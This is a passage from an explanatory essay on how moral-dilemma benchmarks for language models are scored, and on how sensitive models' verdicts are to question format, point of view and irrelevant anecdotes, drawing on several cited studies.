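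The other models' uncertainty is also ambiguous. Several of the smallest were uncertain about the easy scenarios too, so some of their uncertainty about the hard ones probably came from poor comprehension. Scherrer and colleagues recorded a likelihood of one half whenever a model gave no valid answer to a form of the question, so a model that refused to answer looks the same in the results as one that chose each option equally often.

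An evaluator could still use the saved answers by collecting votes on the 680 scenarios and recalculating the results for those that pass. If the four models' answers remained firm and in agreement on those scenarios, the case for shared preferences would be much stronger.

### Marking contested dilemmas right or wrong

In *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) scored models on the same hard scenarios as part of a benchmark of psychological traits. They describe each scenario as having two unfavourable actions, one of which "aligns more closely with the commonsense". This contradicts Scherrer and colleagues' description of the scenarios, and there was no vote to supply an answer key.

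The best of the nine models, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 74.3 percent, and GPT-4 scored 65.1. Li and colleagues concluded that models could improve a lot at telling which of two questionable actions is better. In one of their examples, a driver who has hit a deer must choose between killing it to end its pain and driving away. A model may lose a point on this example only because it refused to kill an animal.

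The score would still be flawed even if the answer key came from real votes. Suppose every dilemma divides people 65 to 35 and the majority's answer counts as correct. The average person would score 65 percent, about the same as GPT-4. A model could score 100 percent only by siding with the majority every time, which is a defect under the matching standard.

Scoring can also hide useful results. Llama 3 8B scored 30.7 percent, the lowest of all. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so something made the model favour the actions that the key rejects. The cause might have been unusual priorities or a habit of picking options by position, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Li and colleagues found that habit to be more apparent in Llama 3 8B than in GPT-4.

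As a check, the researchers asked about each scenario in two ways, as a choice between A and B and as a yes-or-no question about preferring one action. Mistral 7B's answers matched 98.4 percent of the time on the easy scenarios but only 54.3 percent on the hard ones, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Its score of 68 percent was higher than GPT-4's, but its answers depended so much on the form of the question that they reveal very little about its values.

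### When irrelevant details change the answer

Sensitivity to how a dilemma is presented is a model's counterpart to confusion among annotators. Van Nuenen (2026) tested for it in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 129,156 judgments of forum dilemmas from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models. For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict held under small changes to the text but changed when the point of view did, even though the conflict was the same.

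Verdicts were unstable mainly in morally ambiguous cases. Models that varied more over three identical runs of a dilemma also changed their verdict more often when the text changed, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.71. The kidney participants wavered similarly on close pairs. A changed verdict on a contested dilemma may therefore show only that the model leaned weakly toward its first answer, so a small change in the text could reverse it.

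Clear-cut dilemmas are a better test than contested ones of whether something has gone wrong. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated anecdotes before MoralChoice scenarios. The anecdotes were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a bad smell). The researchers then measured how likely each model was to choose the action that follows a moral rule.

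After unpleasant anecdotes, Llama 3.2 3B became over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the clearly better action in the easy scenarios. That is comparable to a batch of annotators starting to vote for clearly worse actions, such as running over a pedestrian. Compared with a neutral anecdote, an unpleasant one lowered that likelihood by little more than 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's decline came from having extra text, whatever its mood.

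Three of the four models, including Llama, are small, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was steadier, and unpleasant anecdotes caused no statistically significant drop from its usual answers on the hard scenarios. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect on easy scenarios but didn't remove it. One model reasoned that an untidy roommate in the anecdote might have put the user in a bad mood.

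An evaluator can compare a model's answers within and across versions of a dilemma to tell whether a split comes from the dilemma's content or from how it is presented. A retest similarly separates wavering annotators from firm ones. Suppose two models each judge it acceptable not to pay the tuition in half of all runs. The first splits evenly in every version. The second always answers "acceptable" when that option comes first and never when it comes second. Their totals are identical, but only the first model's split is related to the brother, the children or the money.
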